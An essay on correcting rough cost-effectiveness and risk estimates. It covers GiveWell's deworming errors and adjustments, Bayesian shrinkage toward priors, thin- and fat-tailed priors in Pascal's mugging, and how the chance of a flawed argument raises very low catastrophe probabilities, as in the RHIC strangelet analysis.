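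The corrected figure was probably too high, since DCP2 had deliberately left out long-term effects. Including them lowered the estimate to about $138 per DALY, and a GiveWell volunteer who built his own estimate got about $83. GiveWell's best guess for deworming overall was $30 to $80, or 9 to 23 times the published cost.

Barry's $100 per life probably had the same kind of flaw. DCP2 also gave a cost of $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY for treating schistosomiasis, but it had misplaced a decimal point, and the correct range was $336 to $692. If a life counts as about 30 DALYs, $3.36 per DALY is about $100 per life. On the same conversion, GiveWell's best guess for deworming is $900 to $2,400 per life. Barry's two wider priors give posteriors of $1,200 and $2,100 if the error is two orders of magnitude, so in this case a very sceptical donor would have been close to GiveWell's best guess.

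One case cannot show how often such errors happen, especially as GiveWell chose this estimate partly because it looked too good. In a guest post for GiveWell (2013), Barry described finding a couple more errors when he later worked through GiveWell's own deworming spreadsheets. One was in the DCP2 spreadsheet, but it was nowhere near as large. Giving What We Can accepted that DCP2 had been wrong, and its *Neglected tropical diseases* discusses the errors as part of what the group had learned since it first wrote about deworming.

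### Discounting the Kenyan trial

GiveWell kept supporting deworming because of evidence that treated children earn more as adults. Researchers had traced the children from the Kenyan school trial ten years later. GiveWell (2016) reported that an average of 2.4 extra years of treatment, at a few dollars per child, had raised their non-agricultural earnings by 15 per cent. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) gives three reasons to doubt such a gain: there was little other good evidence, nobody knew how deworming would raise incomes, and the effect was surprisingly large.

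GiveWell multiplies the deworming trial's result by a replicability adjustment, a fraction that accounts for the chance that the result would not hold up. *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, from April 2023, explains the current value of 13 per cent. The trial showed an income gain of roughly 10 per cent across three follow-up surveys. GiveWell's prior was that a gain of about 1 per cent was plausible. An informal Bayesian update moved its best guess to about 1.4 per cent, which is 13 per cent of the measured effect.

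In the weighted average, GiveWell gave the trial about 4 per cent of the weight and its prior about 96 per cent. Roughly two thirds of the final 1.4 per cent therefore comes from the prior. A donor with a prior of 2 per cent and the same weights would expect a gain of about 2.4 per cent and value the programme about 70 per cent more highly.

The adjustment can be based on more than a hunch. A working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, estimates how much deworming might raise income through better nutrition, cognition and schooling, and compares this with the direct evidence on earnings. SoGive, another charity research group, used similar methods to reach its own figure in *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022). These calculations still rely on judgement about how an extra kilogram of body weight or IQ point in childhood affects adult pay.

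GiveWell separately reduces the expected gain where charities now work in places with fewer worms than the Kenyan trial site had. Infections were unusually heavy during that trial, partly because of an El Niño event. The 2023 estimate also takes off 10 per cent in case the income gains fade over time. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* had earlier criticised GiveWell for assuming they would not. GiveWell's staff answered that they had strong prior beliefs and had already applied a conservative discount, but conceded that they had not defended this choice in public. The institute found both reasons unconvincing. Karnofsky had hoped that public discussion would keep intuitive priors in check, which requires people to publish them.

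GiveWell eventually removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities (Devex, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). It said in a May 2025 grant decision that its model probably overestimated the value of continued treatment (GiveWell 2025). The model assumed that without the programme, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programme began. But in Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from 32 per cent to about 6 per cent.

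### Checks on later grants

GiveWell has since begun to review past grants against its original expectations. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two of these reviews. GiveWell had to correct the report within two weeks because of an error in its impact estimates. One review concerned New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to have children vaccinated. The programme grew from about 70,000 children a year in 2020 to about 1.5 million in 2023, and GiveWell still counts it among the best that donors can support. In the other review, of a vitamin A programme in Nigeria, GiveWell found that fewer children were deficient than it had thought, and that more would have received supplements without the programme.

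Analysts often misjudge what would have happened without the money. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell acknowledges that it had underestimated how many people would get bed nets from other sources. Correcting this cut the nets' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 per cent. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on deworming in India, published in January 2026, describes a larger adjustment. Treatment coverage in the states that received help rose from about 55 to 80 per cent. If the grants caused the whole rise, they were about 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark GiveWell uses to compare programmes. After allowing for progress the states might have made anyway and for doubts about the data, GiveWell's best guess was 8 times, with a middle range of 2 to 16.

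A programme can still be cost-effective after its estimated effect is lowered if the money goes where it will do more good. When GiveWell re-examined the trials of vitamin A supplements, it estimated that they lower the risk of death by between 1 and 11 per cent. But GiveWell (2026) still estimated that its latest grant for the supplements was 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, because it could now direct the money to areas where the supplements were likely to do the most good.

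GiveWell's reviews corrected its estimates for bed nets and the Indian grants by a factor of about 3 or less. In Barry's example, errors that small would make the choice of prior almost irrelevant. But GiveWell had examined these programmes closely before funding them, and it was reviewing its own estimates. The reviews also mostly updated inputs such as coverage, and the Indian one did not revisit the effect on lifetime income, the most doubtful number in the model. They are therefore weak evidence about estimates that nobody has vetted. The DCP2 case is a better guide to how large the errors in those can be.

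### Does a made-up prior help?

Coverage Critic argues that shrinking an estimate toward a prior is usually a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a simple solution to a hard problem that requires something people don't usually have. The essay's author spent about two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness models. Shrinkage works well for an organization with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the actual results. Most donors have no such data, so they make up a prior, which on this view they understand no better than the estimate it is supposed to correct.

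The essay illustrates this by imagining atheists asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists. Some might say 10 per cent, others 1 per cent and others 0.001 per cent. All of them mean "unlikely", but in a calculation the highest answer counts for ten thousand times as much as the lowest. When the author estimated the chance of whole-brain emulation (copying a human mind onto a computer), he first thought of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000.

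The essay argues that treating all possibilities as equally likely does not solve the problem, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. In 2011, Brian Slesinsky had similarly suggested that Karnofsky give each of N charities a 1 in N chance of being the best. Karnofsky refused because this would throw away what he already knew.

Coverage Critic also objects to using Karnofsky's gut feelings as a prior. The author argues that anyone who has a prior can draw it as a curve and do the calculation, even if she can't justify the curve. Since Karnofsky said that a formal calculation was rarely reasonable, the author suspects that his intuitions were not priors. The author agrees with many of Karnofsky's conclusions but would call the method ordinary critical thinking.

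When Barry tried to put numbers into the formula in 2011, Karnofsky agreed with Amodei that it was not meant for routine calculation. He thought it was most useful as an argument for his rules of thumb, such as asking for more evidence when acting on a claim would require more of him. He feared that a computed correction would distract donors from more important questions, such as how well DALYs measure the good a programme does. He also trusted his intuitions more than the framework, and said he would probably keep objecting to explicit estimates even if someone found the framework flawed.

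This reply is convincing for the general lesson. A donor doesn't need to know her exact prior to see that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a careful one, and every prior in Barry's example puts the cost above $100. But the objection does apply to GiveWell's treatment of deworming, because its 13 per cent is a computed correction that rests mostly on a chosen prior, although critics can at least dispute a published figure of 1 per cent.

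The reply also gives less support to Karnofsky's argument about Pascal's mugging, which assumes both a prior and a rule for the error at values far beyond any a donor has observed.

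## Does the discount survive if very large effects are only moderately rare?

A normal prior makes very large effects practically impossible. Under the prior in Karnofsky's charts, only about one charity in 10²³ is at least ten standard deviations better than average. Many real quantities, such as personal wealth, have fat-tailed distributions, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. Karnofsky thought this made little difference. His post for GiveWell also allowed for log-normal curves, and he added in the comments that most of his arguments didn't depend on either shape.

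### Shrinking on a logarithmic scale

Suppose that the base-10 logarithms of charities' cost-effectiveness follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, close to the 0.96 of the DCP2 figures. Someone estimates that one charity is a million times as cost-effective as the median, and such estimates have an error of one order of magnitude. On the logarithmic scale, the prior is centred at 0 and the estimate is 6. They get equal weight, so the posterior is centred at 3 with a variance of 0.5.

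A centre of 3 gives a posterior median of 1,000 times the median charity. The mean, which is what matters for expected value, is higher. If the logarithms have mean m and variance v, the formula is

mean = 10^(m + 1.15v)

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. Here it gives 10^(3 + 0.58), or about 3,800 times the median. If the error is three orders of magnitude, the estimate gets only a tenth of the weight and the result is 10^(0.6 + 1.04), or about 43 times. The table gives the posterior mean for other estimates, always as a multiple of the median charity.

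| Estimate | Error of 1 order | Error of 2 orders | Error of 3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 53 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,800 | 130 | 43 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 120,000 | 530 | 86 |

An error of one order of magnitude cuts the claim of a million by a factor of about 270, and an error of three orders cuts it by a factor of about 23,000, to 43 times the median. The prior alone has a mean of 14 times the median, so with the larger error the donor expects only three times as much from this charity as from one she picks at random. Errors of three orders would also make such claims common, with about one estimate in 35 reaching a million, compared with one in 90,000 for errors of one order.

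A bigger claim always gives a higher posterior mean when the error stays the same. Making the claim a hundred times bigger raises the posterior mean tenfold if the error is one order of magnitude, and by about 58 per cent if it is three orders.

This is the opposite of what Karnofsky found with his formula X/(X² + 1), although the errors here also grow roughly in proportion to the estimate, since being off by a factor of ten means being off by more lives when the estimate is higher. Such errors made the curve fall under the normal prior, but on the logarithmic scale the curve only rises, because an ordinary charity would need a very unusual error to look a million times better than it is. If the error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that is a mistake of six standard deviations.

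Karnofsky had in mind estimates that could easily be wrong altogether. To express that in logarithms, the donor has to let the error, measured in orders of magnitude, grow with the claim, so that a claim of a million times the median has an error of six orders and a claim of a billion times has an error of nine. The curve then turns down again. It peaks at about 22 times the median, when the claim is about 470 times the median, and falls slowly toward the prior mean of 14 times, which is what the donor expected before she heard the claim. So the argument against the mugger can work with a log-normal prior, but only if outlandish claims are less reliable even in orders of magnitude, which Karnofsky's original rule did not require.

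The figures in the table also depend on what "unbiased" means. They assume that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Guy Srinivasan, who used log-normal curves to check Amodei's write-up, took "unbiased" to mean that the estimates are right on average. Most of them must then be too low, to make up for a few that are much too high. Each estimate should therefore be discounted less, and the two results for a claim of a million become about 14,000 and 470.

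### Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky eventually argued that the exact shape of the prior matters less than whether the probability of an impact above X falls faster than X rises. He expected his general conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior with this property, and expected any prior without it to have "major strange and problematic implications".

A grant with three possible outcomes shows why this comparison matters. It has a 50 per cent chance of a return of 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a return of 100, and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected value is 0.51, of which the large return contributes 0.01. An analyst reports that the return will be 100. Half the time she identifies the true return, and otherwise she picks one of the three at random, so she is four times as likely to report 100 when that is the true return as when it isn't. Her report raises the large return's contribution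 to about 0.04 and the total to about 0.54.

Suppose the large return is now 10,000. If its prior probability is 1 in a million, the probability has fallen in proportion to the rise in payoff, so the analyst's report has the same effect as before. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the large return adds about 0.4 to the expected value after her report, almost as much as the modest return does. If it is 1 in 100 million, her report has almost no effect.

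A power law is a fat-tailed curve for which this comparison is easy, because the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. A reply to Karnofsky that appeared on LessWrong in 2013 applied one to the number of lives a charity saves with a million dollars. It set the minimum at 10 and the exponent at 1.5:

chance of exceeding x = (10/x)^1.5

One option in 1,000 then saves more than 1,000 lives, at under $1,000 per life, and one in a million saves more than 100,000. The chance falls by a factor of 1,000 when the number of lives rises by a factor of 100, so this prior passes the test. Its mean is 30 lives.

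The 2013 reply argued that an option claimed to save 100,000 lives can still deserve to be chosen. Most of the million options are obviously poor, and a donor can dismiss them once she knows what sort of work they do. She also doesn't need to find the single best one. If she can narrow the options to a hundred, one of which saves 100,000 lives, picking one at random saves at least 1,000 lives on average, which matches the best aid charities in the example. Narrowing them that far takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. People often get stronger evidence than that. For example, a traveller who sees a friend in a foreign city quickly becomes sure who it is, though the odds against meeting that particular person may have been billions to one.

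Karnofsky agreed that it can be reasonable to believe a claim that had a tiny prior probability. He gave the example of someone who generates a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it. Before the announcement, the listener should give that number a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but after hearing it announced once, he should think it is more likely than not the number generated.

The traveller is convinced because few strangers look exactly like her friend. A rough calculation is much weaker evidence if similar calculations often make ordinary charities look just as impressive. On Karnofsky's assumption that the error equals the estimate, a charity that really achieves X is only 1.65 times as likely to get an estimate of X as a charity that achieves nothing, however large X is. Here the two sides disagree about how good the evidence is at least as much as about how rare great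 charities are.

The test is decisive when a prior fails it. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1.5, one option in 10 saves more than 1,000 lives and one in 100 saves more than 100,000. The donor can find the mean by adding the contributions from options that save 10 to 100 lives, 100 to 1,000, and so on. Each range adds about 3.2 times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the prior mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite with an exponent of exactly 1, because every range adds the same amount.

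An infinite mean gives every untested option an infinite expected value, so the donor cannot compare any two of them. It also makes the donor vulnerable to the mugger again. If the error equals the estimate and the exponent is 0.5, the posterior mean grows with the square root of the claim. A claim of a million lives has a posterior mean of about 6,600, and a claim of a trillion has one of about 6.6 million. With an exponent of 1.5, the posterior mean levels off near 30 however large the claim becomes.

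Data on past programmes can't rule such a prior in or out. The next table compares the tails of three curves at multiples of their medians.

| Multiple of the median | Log-normal, spread of 1 order | Power law, exponent 1.5 | Power law, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 63 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 630 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 200,000 |

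The log-normal curve has the fatter tail of the first two up to about a million times the median, and the power law has the fatter tail beyond that. A catalogue of a few hundred health programmes might show that an exponent of 0.5 is wrong for health programmes, but it provides almost no evidence about effects ten billion times the median, which is the range that arguments about astronomical stakes concern.

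Carl Shulman argued that we have a principled reason to expect a fat tail there. Formal versions of Occam's razor, the priors that worried Yudkowsky, favour short descriptions. They give enormous payoffs far too much probability to pass Karnofsky's test, because physical laws that allow vast payoffs take hardly more words to state than laws that allow only small ones. In Shulman's view, a donor who insists on a thin tail without giving a reason has assumed the problem away, since no evidence that fits in a human brain could then convince her that a vast payoff was real. Karnofsky replied that he had not endorsed a particular prior and was not sure whether Shulman had, and that his analysis at least showed how much depends on the prior. Wanting to avoid the mugging is a reason to look for a better prior, but it doesn't show that large effects are improbable.

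### What a thin tail implies

Shulman also raised two objections to thin-tailed priors themselves. The first was that a normal prior all but rules out differences that donors have already seen. It puts about one charity in 30,000 more than four standard deviations above the average, and one in 800 billion more than seven. If the average charity does roughly no good, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations up, and fewer than one charity in 10³⁷ should be ten times as good as that. But the vaccination programmes Shulman had cited were hundreds of times as effective as typical life-saving charity in rich countries. He thought a donor with a normal prior would have to conclude that the eradication of smallpox was a hoax or a systematic mistake, since either would be more probable than such a success.

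Widening the normal curve until it includes vaccination does not help much. Because the curve is symmetrical, the donor would then have to believe that charities that do as much harm as vaccination does good are nearly as common as charities that do that much good. A log-normal prior works much better. If its spread is one order of magnitude, about one option in 150 is at least 300 times as good as the median.

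Nick Beckstead suggested that narrow priors could be defended if they described how much good an action should have been expected to do on the evidence at the time, not how much it did. The success against smallpox would then be weak evidence against a narrow prior, just as a share's thousandfold rise does not prove that investors could have known it was underpriced. He accepted that history might still refute a normal or log-normal prior, but thought it would take subtler evidence. The defence is weaker for vaccination today, since donors can read the trials and the prices before they give.

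Shulman called the second objection the "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving to build a lasting advanced civilization, some work to prevent catastrophes must be immensely cost-effective. His example was again the asteroid search. Under a normal prior, however, it is almost certain that no charity is immensely cost-effective. It follows that humanity is almost certainly headed for early extinction, stagnation or a cramped future. A donor would reach this conclusion just by assuming that charities' cost-effectiveness is normally distributed, without learning anything about asteroids, wars or diseases.

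Suppose that $100 million spent on asteroids removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's conservative figure. The programme then saves 100 lives per dollar in expectation, 100,000 times as many as a programme that saves a life for $1,000. If a donor's prior is log-normal, centred on $1,000 per life with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a programme this good lies five standard deviations above the centre, and the prior gives odds of about 1 in 3.5 million to one at least as good. If she is sure of the cost and the reduction in risk, she can doubt only the figure of 10¹⁶ lives. On Bostrom's largest figure of 10⁵² lives, the programme would be 41 standard deviations above the centre. This is why Shulman thought that a log-normal prior eased his first objection considerably but did not answer the second.

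The 2013 reply made a similar point with a magical coin that always lands heads if the vast future is real and we can protect it, and is fair otherwise. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads favor the first possibility by about a trillion to one, so anyone they would convince cannot have started with odds much worse than a trillion to one against it.

Karnofsky again answered that nobody had proposed a better model that led to different general conclusions, and he doubted that one existed. The log-normal calculation is a fair candidate. It fits the known successes and makes bigger claims count for more at any fixed error, which contradicts his conclusion about the mugger. But it supports his broader conclusion that donors should discount rough estimates far more severely than the 10 or 20 per cent multipliers he criticised.

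He also said that his prior described how good an action is compared with the alternatives, counting all its consequences, and not numbers of lives. If ordinary charity also affects the distant future, the asteroid programme need not be 100,000 times as good as its rivals, so the donor can accept a narrow prior without predicting doom.

### A penalty for unusual influence

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for the prior to fall quickly that does not depend on past charities. If one person controls the fate of N others, at most one person in N + 1 can be in that position. Someone who knows nothing yet about her own place in the world should therefore assign a probability of at most about 1 in N to being the one in control. A mugger who says that N lives depend on her five dollars is claiming that she is in that position, which is less likely the more lives he names.

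This makes the probability fall exactly as fast as the payoff rises, which is the borderline case of Karnofsky's test. Before any evidence comes in, a threat to a million people and a threat to a trillion carry the same expected loss, so the mugger no longer gains by naming a larger number.

Yudkowsky doubted that the penalty worked as well as this suggests. He argued, among other things, that a donor can overcome it for ordinary existential risks. If 10⁵⁰ future lives depend on her action, she needs evidence as strong as 166 heads in a row from the magical coin. Another reader found it strange to call this "just" 166 independent pieces of evidence for a novel argument. Yudkowsky conceded that the word was odd but maintained that such evidence is within conceivable reach. The evidence needed for the mugger's towers of exponents is out of reach, because a person takes in only a few million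 bits a second and would never live long enough to collect it.

A second difficulty appears once the donor has some evidence. If the mugger shows her evidence that is a million times as likely if he is honest as if he is lying, then under the penalty she should treat her choice as if about a million lives depended on it. This holds for any large enough number he named. Yudkowsky was unsure whether that made sense.

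Yudkowsky's most serious objection was that the penalty may change what a donor believes about the world without making her more sceptical of charities. The penalty makes it improbable that she lives just before humanity spreads through space and can affect whether it survives. But future people might run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, and everyone inside one would seem to live at this critical time. Moderate evidence that she has great influence would then mainly support the view that she is in a simulation. Yudkowsky concluded that she should spend her money on making the most closely simulated events pleasant for the people in them, perhaps by improving the meals at decision theory conferences. He expected Karnofsky to reject this advice, and thought Karnofsky should then reject the penalty too.

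Yudkowsky also warned against doubting the evidence but not the prior. A donor who accepts a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ at face value, but says that experts are too overconfident to provide evidence of 10⁵⁰ to one, will never believe in a large effect, even though experts may be just as wrong about the prior.

Any doubt about Hanson's reasoning also brings the original problem back. If the donor is 99 per cent sure that the penalty is correct, she still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong, in which case the probability that the mugger is telling the truth need not fall as the promised number grows. A large enough number then makes that 1 per cent chance dominate her expected-value estimate.

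### Planning for one's own over-optimism

Hanson's penalty applies to the mugger's claim, while *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers mistakes in the victim's own judgement. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has lost his wallet and expects to meet more muggers the next day. Each mugger will ask Pascal how likely he thinks the mugger is to keep his word, then promise enough happy days to make the offer look profitable. Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. An offer worth 100 wallets if the probability is 10⁻¹⁶ is worth a tenth of a wallet if it is 10⁻¹⁹.

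They agree that Pascal should decide now how to respond to muggers, allowing for the errors he is likely to make when he meets one. Arnauld starts with a case in which, given how they look, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability. Pascal cannot tell the two kinds apart, so whatever he guesses, the true probability averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger makes him an offer whose expected value, by Pascal's own estimate, is 1.5 times the value of his wallet.

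If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. Multiplied by the true average, this is worth only 0.75 of a wallet, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should plan to accept. He therefore plans to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and hand his wallet to those who seem especially dishonest. Pascal finds this bizarre, but a mugger who looks less trustworthy must promise more to reach the same estimated value, and if Pascal has underrated him, that larger promise is worth more than the wallet.

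Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his original probability. Arnauld accepts this for the simple case. But Pascal has at least a little skill at judging people, so he should adjust his probability somewhat, and he may well adjust it by the wrong amount.

A second model allows for this. On a logarithmic scale, Pascal's prior for the true probability is a bell curve centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his error has a standard deviation of three. His guesses are too high on average, even though he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. For example, the mean of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value.

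The correction is the log-normal shrinkage described above. Pascal's guess gets about 31 per cent of the weight, and the posterior variance is 2.77. The factors Russell prints are wrong, apparently because they use the inverse of this variance, 0.36, instead of the variance.

| Pascal's guess | True probability on average | Correction | Correction as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Divide by 9 | Divide by 5,000 |
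| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | Multiply by 2.6 | Divide by 225 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Multiply by 900,000 | Multiply by 1,500 |

As in the dialogue, high guesses come down and low guesses go up, but Pascal gets much less protection. Arnauld tells him to refuse a hundredfold return from a mugger who, by Pascal's guess, has a 10⁻¹² chance of being honest, but on the corrected figures Pascal should accept it eagerly. He should lower his guess only if it is above about 4 × 10⁻¹², and even at 10⁻¹⁰ he should refuse only offers that seem to be worth less than about nine wallets.

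A discount of this kind is always finite, so a mugger can always overcome it by promising a large enough payoff. Arnauld admits that this leaves the theoretical problem unsolved, because expected-value reasoning still implies that Pascal should pay for a tiny chance of an enormous enough reward.

Arnauld is more hopeful about an ordinary donor choosing between a well-understood programme, such as nets that prevent deadly fevers, and a long shot that would help far more people. Nobody is inflating the payoff in response to her probabilities, so a finite discount can be enough to change her decision. If the long shot looks five times as good as the nets, but estimates like hers are on average nine times too high, she should buy the nets. To know that, she needs some idea of how large her errors are and how her guess compares with the probabilities she would expect to find. If her guess is surprisingly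 low, she might need to raise it.

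## How does the chance of a flawed argument change a probability?

Arnauld's correction treats Pascal's guess as a measurement that is somewhat off. But if the science behind a calculated probability is mistaken, or someone mixed up two units, the figure may have nothing to do with the truth. Ord and colleagues asked what a reader should believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its reasoning might be wrong in this way.

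Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability with everything taken into account. The rules of probability connect them:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second half of the sum is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe if it does. The report's figure cannot fully include this product. Reaching the same result another way can guard against a mistake in one step, but no argument can allow for every way it might be wrong.

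Suppose the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. She thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and gives that a chance of 1 in 1,000 as well. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had failed. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, her estimate would still be one in a million, because "impossible" only means that P(X | A) is zero.

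### When the correction matters

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The reported probability moves toward the one the reader would accept if the argument failed, and it never moves by more than the chance of failure. The chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 throughout the table.

| Reported probability | Probability if the argument fails | Corrected probability |
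|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.04% |
| All but 1 in a billion | All but 1 in 1,000 | All but 1 in a million |

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed tends to raise very low probabilities and lower very high ones. Moderate probabilities, such as the 10 to 20 per cent that Bostrom reported for this century's existential risk, change little unless the argument is quite likely to be flawed. The same average can be used for amounts, including the value of the future, with expected values in place of probabilities.

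Ord and colleagues accept the general objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability of a catastrophe, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. In their example, it rises a thousandfold. Even if the catastrophe could never happen when the argument was wrong, the estimate would fall by only a tenth of 1 per cent.

Still, allowing for a flawed argument does not always raise a low probability. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong with the draw. A ticket holder has no reason to think a fault would favour her ticket over the others, so her chance of winning is one in ten million either way. The correction is large only when the reader has reason to think the event would be much more likely if the argument failed.

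### Theories, models and calculations

Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the numbers in it. Ord and colleagues thought this left out plain mistakes and errors in the underlying science, so they divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start with Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. They build a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses. Then they calculate the bodies' paths.

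The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems but not for electrons in atoms. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A reader who is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model and 99.5 per cent sure of the calculations should be about 98.4 per cent sure of the whole argument. Multiplying the three figures in this way assumes that calculation errors are no more likely when the theory or the model is wrong.

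Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. From the Earth's temperature and the way heat travels through it, he calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive decay, which heats the Earth but was unknown to physicists at the time. They add that leaving it out today would be a mistake in the model, so whether an error counts as one of theory or of model depends on what scientists know when they make it.

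The model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers, leading physicists who knew the problem was dangerous, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics but had ignored the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

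In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin gave its output in imperial units, but the NASA software that received it expected metric units.

### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues compared their figure of 1 in 1,000 with the rate at which journals retract papers. A 2007 analysis of biomedical research found that about 1 in 16,000 papers had been retracted, but its authors estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws.

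Ord and colleagues also estimated how often risk analysts make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but the researchers doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better, and suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. Audits have found errors in around 88 per cent of working spreadsheets, so the mistakes in DCP2's deworming spreadsheet were unusual mainly for their size.

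A more recent count gives much higher rates for research on artificial intelligence. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as invalid proofs and wrong totals, in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. They found an average of 4.66 per paper. About 27 per cent of the papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake, ranging from 24 to 36 per cent depending on where the paper appeared. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the system found 60 per cent of 90 errors planted in papers, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

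But an argument fails in the relevant sense only if the flaw could change its conclusion, and Bianchi and colleagues also counted mistakes that would merely confuse a typical reader. One of their examples is a paper that overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The rate of argument failure therefore probably lies between the retraction rate and 27 per cent. In the one-in-a-billion example, increasing that rate from 1 in 1,000 to 27 per cent would raise the corrected probability from one in a million to 270 in a million. Both are so far above one in a billion that the reader can ignore the report's number.

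### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets can be stable and negatively charged, one that came to rest could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

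Physicists usually answer such fears by pointing out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw a gap in this reasoning. Any strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in further collisions. But RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest.

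They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. They estimated how many strangelets these collisions would have left in interstellar gas over 10 billion years, and how many of those would have ended up inside new stars. A strangelet that consumed a star could set off something like a supernova, and astronomers would have noticed if this had raised the number of supernovae by half. Each collision therefore has a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁹ of making a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is below 2 in a billion per year.

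Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which is 1.5 million times the calculated risk of 2 in a billion. A flawed proof of safety does not make a machine dangerous, so 0.3 per cent is not the chance of disaster. But the possibility of error adds less than 2 in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

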